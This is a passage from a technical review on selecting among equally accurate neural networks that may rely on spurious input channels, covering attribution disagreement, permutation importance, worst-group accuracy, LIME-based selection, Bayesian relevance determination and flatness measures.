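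In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared models' SHAP scores on 24 tabular datasets, using only examples on which all the models gave the same answer. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' feature scores was below 0.5. Agreement averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and a linear one. In a further comparison, the correlation was below 0.5 in 34.4% of cases for pairs of neural networks, 10.0% for pairs of tree-based models and 6.7% for pairs of linear models.

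Agreement on the selected examples is weaker than agreement on all examples. All five models in the main study agreed on about 68% of test examples, and their average accuracies ranged from 79.2% to 82.7%. The study also used one SHAP algorithm for trees and another for the linear model, which may explain some of the gap between them. Thackshanaramana relies most on an experiment with identical data splits, where two XGBoost models (a type of boosted decision trees) with different seeds agreed perfectly. That agreement may only reflect XGBoost's default settings, which do no random sampling, so changing the seed would produce the same model. The figure for neural networks is the most relevant for choosing between seeds, and it is consistent with what Apicella and colleagues found.

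Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. They consider rankings of features by importance and define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution for j is larger.
- It is stable if it is the same ranking for every model.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

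The theorem assumes that, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, some model in the class gives j the larger attribution and another gives k the larger. Suppose a complete ranking places j above k. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for all models, so it is not faithful to the model that gives k the larger attribution. The same argument applies if k is placed above j, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a computer proof system.

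The assumption follows from symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, then swapping them inside a model leaves its expected loss unchanged and exchanges their attributions. With two identical channels, for example, 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ and 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ are equally accurate but have opposite rankings. The argument requires that the model class include the swapped model and that at least one model treat the two features unequally. If one channel is a noisy copy of the other, the symmetry fails, though the order may still differ between good models. For neural networks, Caraker and colleagues state that the result holds if training makes one feature in each correlated group dominant.

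The theorem does not apply to independent features or to a procedure that always returns the same model. Giving up completeness is another way to avoid it. Caraker and colleagues average SHAP scores over many trained models, which leaves interchangeable features roughly tied. Their experiments suggest that 25 models are enough to bring the rate of reversed rankings below 1%.

That average describes what the training procedure tends to produce. Someone choosing among several trained networks should give up stability instead, because they want to know how the networks differ. The theorem allows a separate, faithful ranking for each network.

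### Inputs that never occur

Permuting or blanking a channel can create inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows how this can distort importance scores. If two features are strongly dependent, permuting one produces combinations absent from the training data, and the score then reflects how the model extrapolates to them. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes the same point about a nearly redundant feature, which can cause a large rise in loss when permuted even though it adds almost no information.

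Ewald and colleagues give an extreme case. Let x₁ and the label be independent, each with variance 1, let x₂ equal x₁, and let the model be x₁ − x₂. On real data the output is always 0 and the squared loss is 1. Permuting x₁ raises the loss to 3, so x₁ has a permutation importance of 2, although it is unrelated to the label and does not affect any prediction on real data.

One remedy is to draw the replacement value from the channel's distribution given the other channels, which keeps the combination plausible. A channel that exactly copies another then gets its own value back, so its importance is zero. In the suppressor example, the replacement is limited to interference levels that could have produced the observed x₁, and accuracy still falls by 22.5 points. Conditioning makes no difference for a distractor that is independent of the other channels, so the permutation trap remains and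 the tester has to measure how much the network's output changes.

Realistic replacements for pictures are hard to produce. The full title of the 2019 paper states that variable importance "requires at least one more model". That can be a model that generates plausible values for the channel or a network retrained without the channel, though retraining again raises the question of whether the result describes the original network. It is often enough to preserve the pictures' dependence on a few chosen variables, for example by swapping pictures only between examples recorded by the same camera.

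Developers can check a blanking result by trying several replacements for the channel, such as zeros, the average picture and real pictures from other examples. If the network's answers flip often with zeros but rarely with real pictures, the flips probably happen because an empty channel is unusual input. Developers can also blank the channel in a random share of training examples so that an empty channel is no longer unusual, but this produces a different network from the one they had.

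Conditional replacement is the wrong choice when the unnatural combinations that permutation creates may occur in use. If a network splits its weight between two identical sensors, each has a conditional importance of zero, whatever the split. If one sensor then fails and returns unrelated values, ordinary permutation better predicts the loss of performance. This problem does not arise for an independent distractor whose range of values stays the same, because the data distribution already includes every combination of its values with those of the relevant channel.

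## Choosing between equally accurate networks when the distractor is known

Someone who knows which channel a network should ignore can choose between candidates with the same validation accuracy by comparing them on a counterfactual test set, comparing their worst-group accuracy, capping their reliance on the distractor, or looking at explanations of individual predictions. These methods need different data and can lead to different choices.

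### Rules based on measurement

The developer first decides which candidates count as equally accurate. At 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.08 percentage points, so a tolerance of 0.1 or 0.2 points keeps networks whose lower accuracy could easily be due to chance.

To select by counterfactual accuracy, the developer runs each remaining candidate on a counterfactual test set and keeps the one with the most correct answers. This requires labelled images and a way to edit the distractor. The editing is easy if the distractor is a separate channel, but hard if it is the background of a photograph. Testing takes little computation: 20 candidates on 10,000 altered images need 200,000 forward passes, fewer than one network makes in four epochs of training on MNIST. As with any selection, the chosen network's reported accuracy should come from a second set of altered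 images.

A developer can select a network by worst-group accuracy without any editing. Each group combines a label with a value of the distractor, such as sevens shown with a shoe. The developer computes accuracy for each group in the validation set and chooses the candidate whose lowest group accuracy is highest. The main drawback is that someone has to record the distractor's value for every validation image. Each group also needs enough images for a reliable accuracy estimate.

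Group accuracies can differ a lot between networks with the same average accuracy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) list average and worst-group accuracies for several training methods in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. On MetaShift, a photograph dataset with varying contexts, ordinary training has an average accuracy of 91.3% and training on rebalanced data has 91.2%, but their worst-group accuracies are 82.6% and 85.6%. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the method with the better worst-group accuracy has a lower average. Ordinary training gets 95.1% on average and 62.6% in the worst group, while Group DRO, which gives extra weight during training to the groups with the highest loss, gets 91.4% and 89.0%. A tolerance of 0.1 points in average accuracy would have ruled out Group DRO regardless of its worst-group accuracy.

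To apply a reliance cap, the developer measures each candidate's label-flip rate, which is how often its answer changes when the distractor is set to other values that could occur in use. They discard every candidate above a stated limit and choose the most accurate of the rest. The flip rate can be measured on unlabeled data. It is also safer than score changes for comparing networks, because doubling all of a network's scores doubles the score change without changing any answer. The developer has to set the limit based on the application, and needs new candidates if all of them exceed it.

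### Three candidates and four rankings

Suppose the task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high digits (5 to 9), with equal numbers of each. In 99% of the 10,000 validation images, a low digit appears with a shirt or a high digit appears with a shoe. Network C treats a shirt as strong evidence for a low digit. Network D gives moderate weight to both garments. Network E ignores the type of garment but adds the picture's brightness to its score for "high".

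| Measure | Network C | Network D | Network E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 99.41% | 99.45% | 99.38% |
| Accuracy with each digit's usual garment swapped for the other | 91.0% | 89.0% | 99.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 84% | 88% | 99.2% |
| Answers changed by random garments up to four times as bright | 4.5% | 5.5% | 20% |

From highest to lowest, the networks rank D, C, E on validation accuracy; E, C, D on counterfactual accuracy; and E, D, C on worst-group accuracy. Reliance is lowest for C, followed by D and then E. A reliance cap of 5% leaves only C, but a cap of 6% also leaves D, which has higher validation accuracy than C and would then be selected.

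Only rescaling shows that network E uses brightness, as with network B. The counterfactual average hides an imbalance in network C, which correctly classifies 98% of low digits with shoes but only 84% of high digits with shirts. For network D, the corresponding figures are 90% and 88%.

Network E is the best choice if the camera will stay the same, but the worst if a new camera may produce much brighter pictures, because its accuracy falls to about 80% on brightened images. A developer who does not know which will happen can test each network under every plausible alteration and compare their lowest accuracies, which are 91% for C, 89% for D and about 80% for E.

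### Choosing by explanation

Explanations can help when nobody can edit the distractor or label its values, if a person can recognise it. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time, and tested whether it helps with model selection. LIME makes many copies of an input with random parts removed, such as words in a text or patches in an image, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The linear model can use only a few parts of the input (ten in this experiment), and the weights it assigns to those parts are the explanation.

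In the selection experiment, classifiers sorted reviews into positive and negative, using separate datasets of 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial "noisy" features. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% of those in the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both. If the ten features all favour the same class and occur independently within each class, a classifier using only these features could be right 68% of the time on validation data but only 50% on test data.

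They then repeatedly trained pairs of random forests with 30 trees each until the two validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other and the two test accuracies were at least 5% apart. The validation set had 320 reviews, so each review changed the accuracy by about 0.3%. The two forests must therefore have classified the same number of validation reviews correctly.

A program simulated the user. It received explanations of B validation reviews and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy. It then counted the untrustworthy predictions across the whole validation set. With LIME, a prediction was untrustworthy if removing the marked features from the linear model changed its prediction. The program chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions, and the choice was correct if that forest had the higher test accuracy.

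Ribeiro and colleagues averaged 800 runs and reported how often the program picked the better forest only in a graph, plotted against the number of reviews the program saw. Guessing would be right half the time. LIME did consistently better than a greedy method that removes the most influential words one by one. A third method, based on gradients of a smooth approximation to the classifier, did only slightly better than guessing. LIME worked best when an algorithm chose reviews whose explanations together covered many important features, and this helped most when the program saw only a few reviews.

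Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual Local Explanation for Black Box Classifiers*, repeated the experiment with their own method, which also gives weights to pairs of words. It picked the better forest slightly more often than LIME when the program was given few reviews, and slightly less often when it was given many. The greedy method again did worse. They too report success rates only in graphs.

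The experiment shows that explanations can help identify which of two models will do better, even when validation accuracy does not. But the simulated user recognised every artificial feature it saw and never mistook a real word for one, whereas real users may make both kinds of mistake. The artificial features were also separate items that LIME could remove one at a time. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that removing image patches could not explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", and network E's use of overall brightness would be similarly hard to detect this way.

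Some of the "better" forests may have scored higher by chance. The test set had 400 reviews, so a gap of 5 points is 20 reviews. If one forest is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the reviews, the standard error of the gap is about 2.2 points, and training pairs until the gap reaches 5 points will sometimes produce a gap that is due to chance. No method could reliably identify the higher-scoring forest in those pairs.

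The experiment also omits an obvious comparison, the counterfactual test. Anyone who knows which ten features are artificial can resample them in the validation set and measure accuracy directly, without explanations. Explanations are more useful when a person would recognise a bad feature but could not have named it beforehand.

Ribeiro and colleagues studied that situation with human subjects. They trained two classifiers to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, one on the original posts and one after removing many features that would not generalise. The word "Posting", which comes from message headers, appeared in 22% of the original training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The first classifier was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts and the second 88.6%. On new web pages about the same two subjects, the first was 57.3% accurate and the second 69.0%.

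Workers recruited online, 100 for each way of producing explanations, compared both classifiers' explanations of six documents side by side. They knew the basics of religion but were not machine-learning experts. They were good at identifying the classifier that generalised better, whichever explanations they saw, and did best with LIME and well-chosen documents. However, every worker judged the same pair of classifiers, so the study shows little about how often people would succeed with other pairs. The classifier that generalised better also scored 5.4 points lower on held-out posts, so a developer who considered only near-ties would never have shown it to the workers.

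In another test, 27 graduate students saw ten predictions from a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of them trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students had no good classifier to compare it with, so the test does not show whether explanations would also have made them distrust a good one.

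Explanations take more computing than a counterfactual test, and more of people's time. In 2016, explaining one prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes, so explaining predictions on ten images for each of three candidate networks would have taken five hours. Explaining a random forest's prediction took under three seconds.

### Accuracy from a handful of examples

Worst-group accuracy depends on the smallest groups, where accuracy is hardest to measure. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for an accuracy of 80% in groups of different sizes.

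| Images in the group | Correct answers | Plausible range for the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 28–99% |
| 10 | 8 | 44–97% |
| 50 | 40 | 66–90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% |

With two images, the only possible scores are 0%, 50% and 100%, and even a perfect score is consistent with a true accuracy as low as 16%. A developer needs about 290 images per network to distinguish a group accuracy of 80% from one of 70% four times out of five, if each network is tested on different images. Testing both networks on the same images usually requires fewer.

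Taking the lowest of several noisy scores also makes a network look worse than it is. If a network is 90% accurate in each of four groups and each group has ten validation images, its lowest group score will be 80% on average.

The problem grows with the number of candidates. Suppose two minority groups have two validation images each. A poor network that is right half the time in these groups has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four images right. A good network that is right 90% of the time has a 66% chance. Among 95 poor networks and 5 good ones, about six poor ones and three good ones will get all four right. A developer who picks one of these at random will probably get a poor network.

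In the digit example, the validation set contains only 50 high digits with shirts. Network C gets 42 of them right and network D gets 44, a difference too small to show which is more accurate on this group. Swapping the garments in all the images increases the group to about 5,000, so a developer who can edit the distractor should also measure worst-group accuracy on edited images.

### A test with two validation images per group

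In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) encountered this problem when they compared five methods for correcting image classifiers that rely on a spurious cue. They made two versions of each of four datasets, with 800 training and 200 validation images per version. The cues included background brightness, a watermark and the colour cast of microscope slides from different hospitals. Each minority group had eight training and two validation images. A fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, had a natural cue (the follicle's size) and larger minority groups.

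A ResNet-18 was first trained on each dataset, and the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy was kept. In one dataset, the task was to tell a dark square from a bright one, and the distractor was the brightness of the background. The selected network scored 97.5% on validation data, but 51.1% on test images with equal numbers from each group and 1.8% in the worst group.

For four of the five correction methods, they then chose settings by average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. This gives two images in a minority group as much weight as 98 in a majority group. When there are two such minority groups and the network is right half the time in each, the standard error of the average is about 12.5 points.

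P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the cue and removes it. The developer has to choose which layer to apply it to. On one version of a task to recognise blond hair, where the cue was gender, validation results favoured layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. On the follicle data, the chosen network had an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test set. With a different way of calculating the direction and no other change, it would have been 81.1%. But that test set had only about 150 images, so each figure has a standard error of perhaps three or four percentage points, and some of the gap may be due to chance.

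Errors in the group labels made selection worse. Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels inferred by clustering maps of the pixels each network used. In a task to recognise smiling faces, with a watermark as the cue, only 20% of the images that the clustering placed in one minority group belonged there. Using these labels and RR-ClArC, which penalises a network's sensitivity to the cue, they selected a network with an average group accuracy of 57.0%. The network chosen with correct labels got 68.7%, and another of the 20 candidates that did best on validation data scored about as well as that. The test set had 19,400 images, so measurement noise does not explain the gap.

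With inferred labels on the follicle data, using validation results to choose among the top candidates was no better than choosing at random. The selected network scored 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Selection worked better on the squares, where two images can represent a group fairly well. Selection also mattered less for Group DRO, which had fewer settings to search and so fewer chances to find a network that did well in validation by luck.

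Delzer and Bender used one architecture and started from one trained network per dataset, so their ranking of correction methods may not hold elsewhere. The problem with selection is more general because it comes from the small size of the groups. Even adding all eight minority training images to the validation set would have given only ten images per group.

Many methods that train without group labels still need them for model selection. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, describe great interest in methods that do not require group annotation "except for model selection". Some of these methods train an extra model to predict which examples belong to the minority. A method tuned on hundreds of labelled minority images may do much worse without them, so anyone comparing such methods should ask how their developers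 chose the training length and other settings.

The fifth method in Delzer and Bender's comparison, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses no group labels. It edits images until the network changes its answer, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. Delzer and Bender chose how long to train by the share of edits for which the teacher agreed with the network. This method had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions. But the teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, so the method replaced group labels with another source of knowledge about the task. The method also added edited images to the training data, and the comparison does not separate the benefit of those images from the benefit of better selection.

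### Training a pool with a real choice in it

None of these rules helps if every candidate relies on the distractor, and training with more random seeds may only produce more networks that do. Teney and colleagues show this with collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a garment and a vehicle. In training, each picture alone is enough to determine the label. In each of four test sets, only one picture matches the label and the others are random. An ordinarily trained network scored 99.8% on the test set where the handwritten digit matched the label and about 50% on the other three.

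To get a more varied pool, Teney and colleagues train several networks together and add two penalties to the usual loss. Write ∇f for a network's input gradient. The first penalty is

cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂),

averaged over training images and pairs of networks. It is zero when the gradients are at right angles, which means that small random changes to the image affect the two outputs independently. The penalty therefore pushes the networks to use different features.

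By itself, this penalty is too easy to satisfy, because networks can rely on different isolated pixels. The second penalty is

‖proj(∇f) − ∇f‖²,

where proj projects the gradient onto the directions in which natural images vary. Teney and colleagues learn these directions from unlabelled images. The penalty discourages sensitivity to changes that real images would not show, such as a change in one isolated pixel. They then switch off both penalties and fine-tune each network on the parts of the image to which it responds most strongly, with the other parts replaced by content from other images.

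| Accuracy of the best network for each picture | Handwritten digit | House number | Garment | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 networks, first penalty only | 99.5% | 58.1% | 66.8% | 63.0% |
| 8 networks, both penalties, then fine-tuning | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Training on data where only that picture is informative | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

With both penalties, eight networks were enough to include one close to the best achievable accuracy for each picture. But a network that uses the vehicle alone would get only about two thirds of ordinary validation images right, so a developer looking for such a network would have to accept a loss of validation accuracy much larger than 0.1 points.

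The developer also needs some images in which the input channels differ, though these do not need labels. In the collage experiment, the unlabelled images included test images in which the four pictures varied independently. Suppose instead that two channels x₁ and x₂ are equal in every available image, so that they only vary together. A network that uses x₁ alone has gradient (1, 0) and one that uses x₂ alone has gradient (0, 1), but both gradients have the same projection, (½, ½), onto the direction in which the images vary. The second penalty therefore pushes both networks towards equal use of the two channels, which does not help the developer choose between them.

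Teney and colleagues also tried the approach on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for testing tumour detection at hospitals that supplied no training data. They kept the internal features of a trained network and trained 12 new classifiers on them. The best classifier in each run averaged 81.6% accuracy at the test hospitals, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. Accuracy on new images from the training hospitals did not correlate with accuracy at the test hospitals, so it could not have been used to pick the best classifier.

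Teney and colleagues used the test labels to find the best network for each test set, so these results depend on perfect selection. The training data cannot show which network is best, because the labels in the collages fit the handwritten digit and the garment equally well. Only someone who knows the purpose of the task can say which one the network should use. That knowledge can come from an expert who inspects the networks, from records of what people look at when they do the task, or from labelled examples collected under new conditions.

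A small number of labelled examples may be enough to choose between networks if the candidates differ widely. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test-hospital images, fewer than 1,000, the networks' accuracies on those images had a 99.87% correlation with their accuracies on the full test data. But the images should come from where the network will be used. The best classifier for the hospitals in the benchmark's validation set was typically not the best for those in its test set, even though both sets were new to the networks.

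## Choosing between equally accurate networks when the distractor is unknown

Developers often don't know which input channel, if any, a network should ignore. They can then compare candidates only by what they can measure without knowing this, such as the loss, the weights and the outputs. No fixed rule based on these measurements can always be right, because when given the same candidates trained on the collages, it would choose the same network whether the developer wants a digit classifier or a garment classifier. A rule can work only if using the distractor has some measurable side effect, such as a higher loss, more active units or greater sensitivity to changes in the weights.

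### Validation loss

The simplest change is to rank candidates by average validation loss instead of accuracy, because the loss can reveal a distractor that shifts the scores but rarely changes an answer.

In the Gaussian example with an independent distractor, the network that ignores the distractor has an average logistic loss of 0.0038 and the one with a = 0.3 has 0.0058, provided the developer has scaled each network's scores to minimise its loss. If the developer tests both networks on the same 10,000 images, the gap in loss is about three standard errors, while the gap in accuracy is just under two. Validation loss is therefore the more reliable criterion here.

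Comparing the networks by loss is less reliable if their scores are badly scaled. If the first network's scores are two and a half times too large, its loss is 0.0062, and the second network has the lower loss despite being less accurate. Long training tends to inflate scores, because larger weights keep reducing the loss on examples that the network already classifies correctly. A developer can correct for this by fitting one scaling factor per network on validation data, which doesn't change any of the network's answers.

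Scaling does not help with a spuriously correlated distractor. If x₂ is the label plus unit noise, giving x₂ its best weight lowers the validation loss from 0.0038 to 0.0022. Validation loss, like accuracy, then favours the network that uses the distractor.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested how well many selection criteria find the network with the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted or perturbed images. They used three types of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and scored each criterion from 0 (always picked the best candidate) to 1 (always picked the worst). Validation accuracy scored 0.178, random choice 0.394 and validation loss 0.435.

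This may be partly because they kept only networks with a training loss of 0.01 or less, whose scores may be inflated to very different degrees. Their target also differs from accuracy in use, because a network that does badly on both kinds of image can still have a small gap.

In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) found that no criterion was always best for choosing a checkpoint within one training run. When training ran to its planned end, selecting by the metric of interest, such as accuracy, often did at least as well as selecting by validation loss. Their experiments don't address distractors whose links to the label change once the network is in use.

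### Sparsity combined with validation error

A network may need extra hidden units to process a distractor, so a developer could prefer the candidate with fewer hidden units. *Extrapolation and learning equations* (Martius and Lampert, 2016) uses such a rule for networks that learn formulas from units such as sines, cosines and products. During part of training, Martius and Lampert penalise the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many to zero. They count a hidden unit as active if the size of its incoming weights times the size of its outgoing weights exceeds 0.01.

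They then rank the candidates twice, by validation error (rank r_v) and by number of active units (rank r_s), and choose the one with the smallest

r_v² + r_s².

A network with the lowest error and the fourth-fewest units scores 1² + 4² = 17. A network that ranks third on error and second on units scores 3² + 2² = 13 and is chosen instead, because the lower score wins. If all candidates tie on validation error, the rule selects the one with the fewest units.

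Their method worked well on a simulated pendulum. On test points from the training range, the typical error was 0.010 for the formula network and 0.014 for a standard network. On points up to twice as far out, it was 0.016 for the formula network and 0.364 for the standard one. The two networks differed in type as well as in selection rule, so this comparison does not show how much the rule contributed.

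The rule can also pick a wrong formula. One target contained the product of x₂ and a cosine, which requires at least six active units. The selected network had only five, because it had found a sum of a sine and a cosine that closely matches the product when x₂ is between −2 and 2. For another target, nine out of ten runs never found the true formula, even though it was sparser than the formulas they found. On X-ray measurements of the elements, the combined rule returned only a simple square law, so Martius and Lampert selected by validation error alone.

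The rule also has a problem with distractors, because it counts hidden units rather than input channels. A unit that computes x₁ + 0.3·x₂ counts the same as one that computes x₁. Counting the channels with non-zero weights would distinguish these two units, as well as network A from network B. It would not distinguish a network that uses only the digit from one that uses only the garment.

### Bayesian evidence with one scale per input

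Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The evidence for a model is the probability it assigns to the observed labels, averaged over the prior. A flexible model can fit many possible sets of labels, so it assigns less probability to each. The evidence therefore penalises flexibility that isn't needed to fit the data.

Automatic relevance determination, developed by David MacKay and Radford Neal, gives each input its own prior scale. A scale near zero forces that input's weights towards zero. The method chooses the scales that maximise the evidence, without a validation set or information about which inputs are distractors.

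Faul and Tipping, in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, worked out what happens to one input of a linear model with Gaussian noise when the other scales are fixed. Let v be the prior variance of the input's weight, x the vector of its values over the training set and t the vector of labels. Let C be the covariance matrix that the noise and the other inputs give to the labels, and define

S = xᵀC⁻¹x and Q = xᵀC⁻¹t.

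S measures how much the input varies, after allowing for the other inputs, and Q measures how well it matches what they leave unexplained. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the evidence is

ℓ(v) = ½[vQ²/(1 + vS) − ln(1 + vS)].

The first term is the gain from fitting the labels better, and the second is the penalty for extra flexibility. The slope of ℓ has the same sign as Q² − S − vS². If Q² is greater than S, the evidence peaks at v = (Q² − S)/S². Otherwise the slope is negative for every positive v, so the best scale is exactly zero and the input drops out of the model.

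For an independent distractor, Q reflects only chance agreement with the labels. If the rest of the model is correct, Q has mean 0 and variance S, so Q² is below S about 68% of the time, and the distractor then gets no weight. In the other 32% of cases, the prior reduces the distractor's estimated weight from Q/S to (Q/S)(1 − S/Q²), which is half as large when Q² = 2S.

If a distractor predicts the label, its Q grows with the data. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, S is 10,000, and the distractor's best weight is 0.1 because it carries information that the other inputs lack. Then Q is about 1,000 and Q²/S is about 100. Maximizing the evidence keeps 99% of the weight, and would keep more with more data. The evidence cannot account for the possibility that the correlation may disappear in use.

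If the distractor exactly copies the relevant input, C depends on the two scales only through their sum, v₁ + v₂. Every way of dividing that sum between v₁ and v₂ gives the same evidence, so we can't use the evidence to choose a channel.

The number of scales also matters for an image channel. Consider a channel of 784 independent noise pixels, with many more training examples than pixels. If each pixel has its own scale, about 250 keep some weight by chance, and the channel's combined weight a falls only to about 58% of its value without a prior. If the whole channel shares one scale, a usually falls to zero or to a few per cent of that value.

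*Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* describes how MacKay used the method to win a 1993 contest on predicting a building's energy use. The networks received weather readings averaged over several time spans, along with the time and holidays, and MacKay didn't know which of these mattered. To see how much the separate scales helped, he trained the finished networks further with only three shared scales, and their validation error rose by 5% to 30%. On the contest's test data, the networks with separate scales had lower error on electricity (10.3% against 11.4%) and cooling water (13.0% against 13.5%), but higher error on hot water (15.2% against 14.2%).

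MacKay ranked trained networks by validation error rather than by the evidence, because computing the evidence was numerically unreliable. He then averaged the predictions of the best ones. He also warned that maximising the evidence over many scales at once can give an unrepresentative answer. There is therefore better support for using automatic relevance determination to reduce a network's use of irrelevant inputs during training than for using it to choose between trained networks.

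### When the shortcut is simpler than the intended rule

Sparsity and evidence both favour simple solutions. That helps if the intended rule is simpler than the rule that uses the distractor, as with the pendulum. In *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) built a dataset in which the rule that uses the distractor is simpler.

Each example belongs to one of two classes and has two groups of inputs. In the first group, the classes form intertwined spirals, which only a very curved boundary can separate. In the second, they form compact clusters. The examples come from several environments, or separate sources of data. The spirals are the same in every environment, but the clusters change position. In a small version with two environments, a vertical line separates the clusters of the two classes in one environment, and a horizontal line separates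 them in the other. When a developer pools the data from both, one diagonal line classifies every example correctly.

The diagonal line between the clusters is a shortcut that has a large margin and needs only small weights. A network learns it quickly, noise in the inputs barely affects it, and it is perfectly accurate on held-out data from the same environments. Validation loss, sparsity and a prior that favours small weights would all rank it above the spirals. In the test data the spirals are unchanged but the clusters are random, so a network that uses only the clusters is right half the time.

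Parascandolo and colleagues trained networks with dropout, batch normalisation and penalties on the absolute or squared size of the weights. None of these methods made the networks learn the spirals. The researchers did not test the methods as selection rules, but a rule that selects networks by the same preference, such as one for small weights, has the same weakness.

Their own method, the AND-mask, changes a weight only when the gradients from enough environments agree on the direction. It was the only method they tested that reached perfect test accuracy. Using it doesn't require knowing which inputs are the distractor, but in this experiment it did require knowing which environment each example came from. A developer who has recorded the hospital or camera that produced each image already has this kind of information.

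*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) found a similar preference for simple cues in pictures of coloured shapes. In the training data, an object's colour, shape, size and orientation each determined the label. Three types of network relied mainly on colour. Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest network that could learn it with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. A developer who wanted a shape classifier but chose the simplest solution would therefore get a colour classifier.

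### Curvature and the local learning coefficient

Another idea is to prefer networks whose loss changes little when their weights change slightly. Such a network is at a flat minimum of the loss. A network that fits the training data through finely tuned weights that respond to accidental details may be at a sharp minimum instead. The usual measures of flatness come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions.

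For a linear model with squared loss, the Hessian depends on the inputs but not on the weights, so a model that relies on a distractor has the same curvature as one that ignores it. With logistic loss, curvature falls as the margins grow, so a spurious cue that widens the margins can make a minimum flatter.

The measure also depends on how the network is parameterized. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w, sets negative results to zero, and then multiplies by u. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing u by 10 leaves every output unchanged but multiplies the curvature with respect to u by 100. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) argues that such problems require rethinking what flatness means for deep networks.

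The experimental results are mixed. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Nakai and colleagues, a standard measure of sharpness scored 0.144, slightly better than validation accuracy at 0.178, but their uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. The size of the input gradient scored 0.135, but it measures sensitivity to all inputs together, so it doesn't distinguish useful sensitivity from reliance on a distractor.

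*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found cases where solutions learned from larger datasets were sharper on a smaller dataset's loss but performed better on new data. Scimeca and colleagues plotted the loss surface around networks that used different cues and found it flatter around the colour network than around the orientation network, so choosing the flattest minimum would again favour colour.

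The local learning coefficient measures flatness by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the coefficient. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain it as a count of the parameters that matter. If N_free of a network's N parameters can change without affecting the loss, and each of the others raises the loss quadratically, then

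λ = ½(N − N_free).

The coefficient λ also appears in a corrected version of the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models. Under the corrected version, the preferred model is the one with the lowest nL + λ ln n, where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss.

A hidden unit that reads only a 784-pixel picture channel shows why this might penalise distractor use. If the unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights have no effect, and the unit adds ½ to λ. If the network uses the unit and needs a particular pattern of incoming weights, the unit can add up to 392. But a complicated rule based on the relevant input adds to λ in the same way, so a network that uses a simple shortcut based on the distractor can still have the lower λ.

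The coefficient is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a partly trained network may not be at one. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that weight settings with equal loss can represent different functions. They therefore replace the ordinary loss with the average squared difference between the outputs of the original and altered networks on the training inputs. This ensures that the outputs match on those inputs, but not on combinations that never occurred in training. With two identical channels, for example, λ is the same for every split of the weight between them. They propose the measure for studying a network's internal structure, not for choosing between networks.

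### Forty-eight candidates under a changed distribution

Such measures can be tested directly by training many networks, choosing one with each measure, and seeing how the chosen networks perform on data from a different distribution. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) did this for tasks in biology in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*. They ran 20 or 30 replications per task, each time training 48 networks with different learning rates, sizes and other settings.

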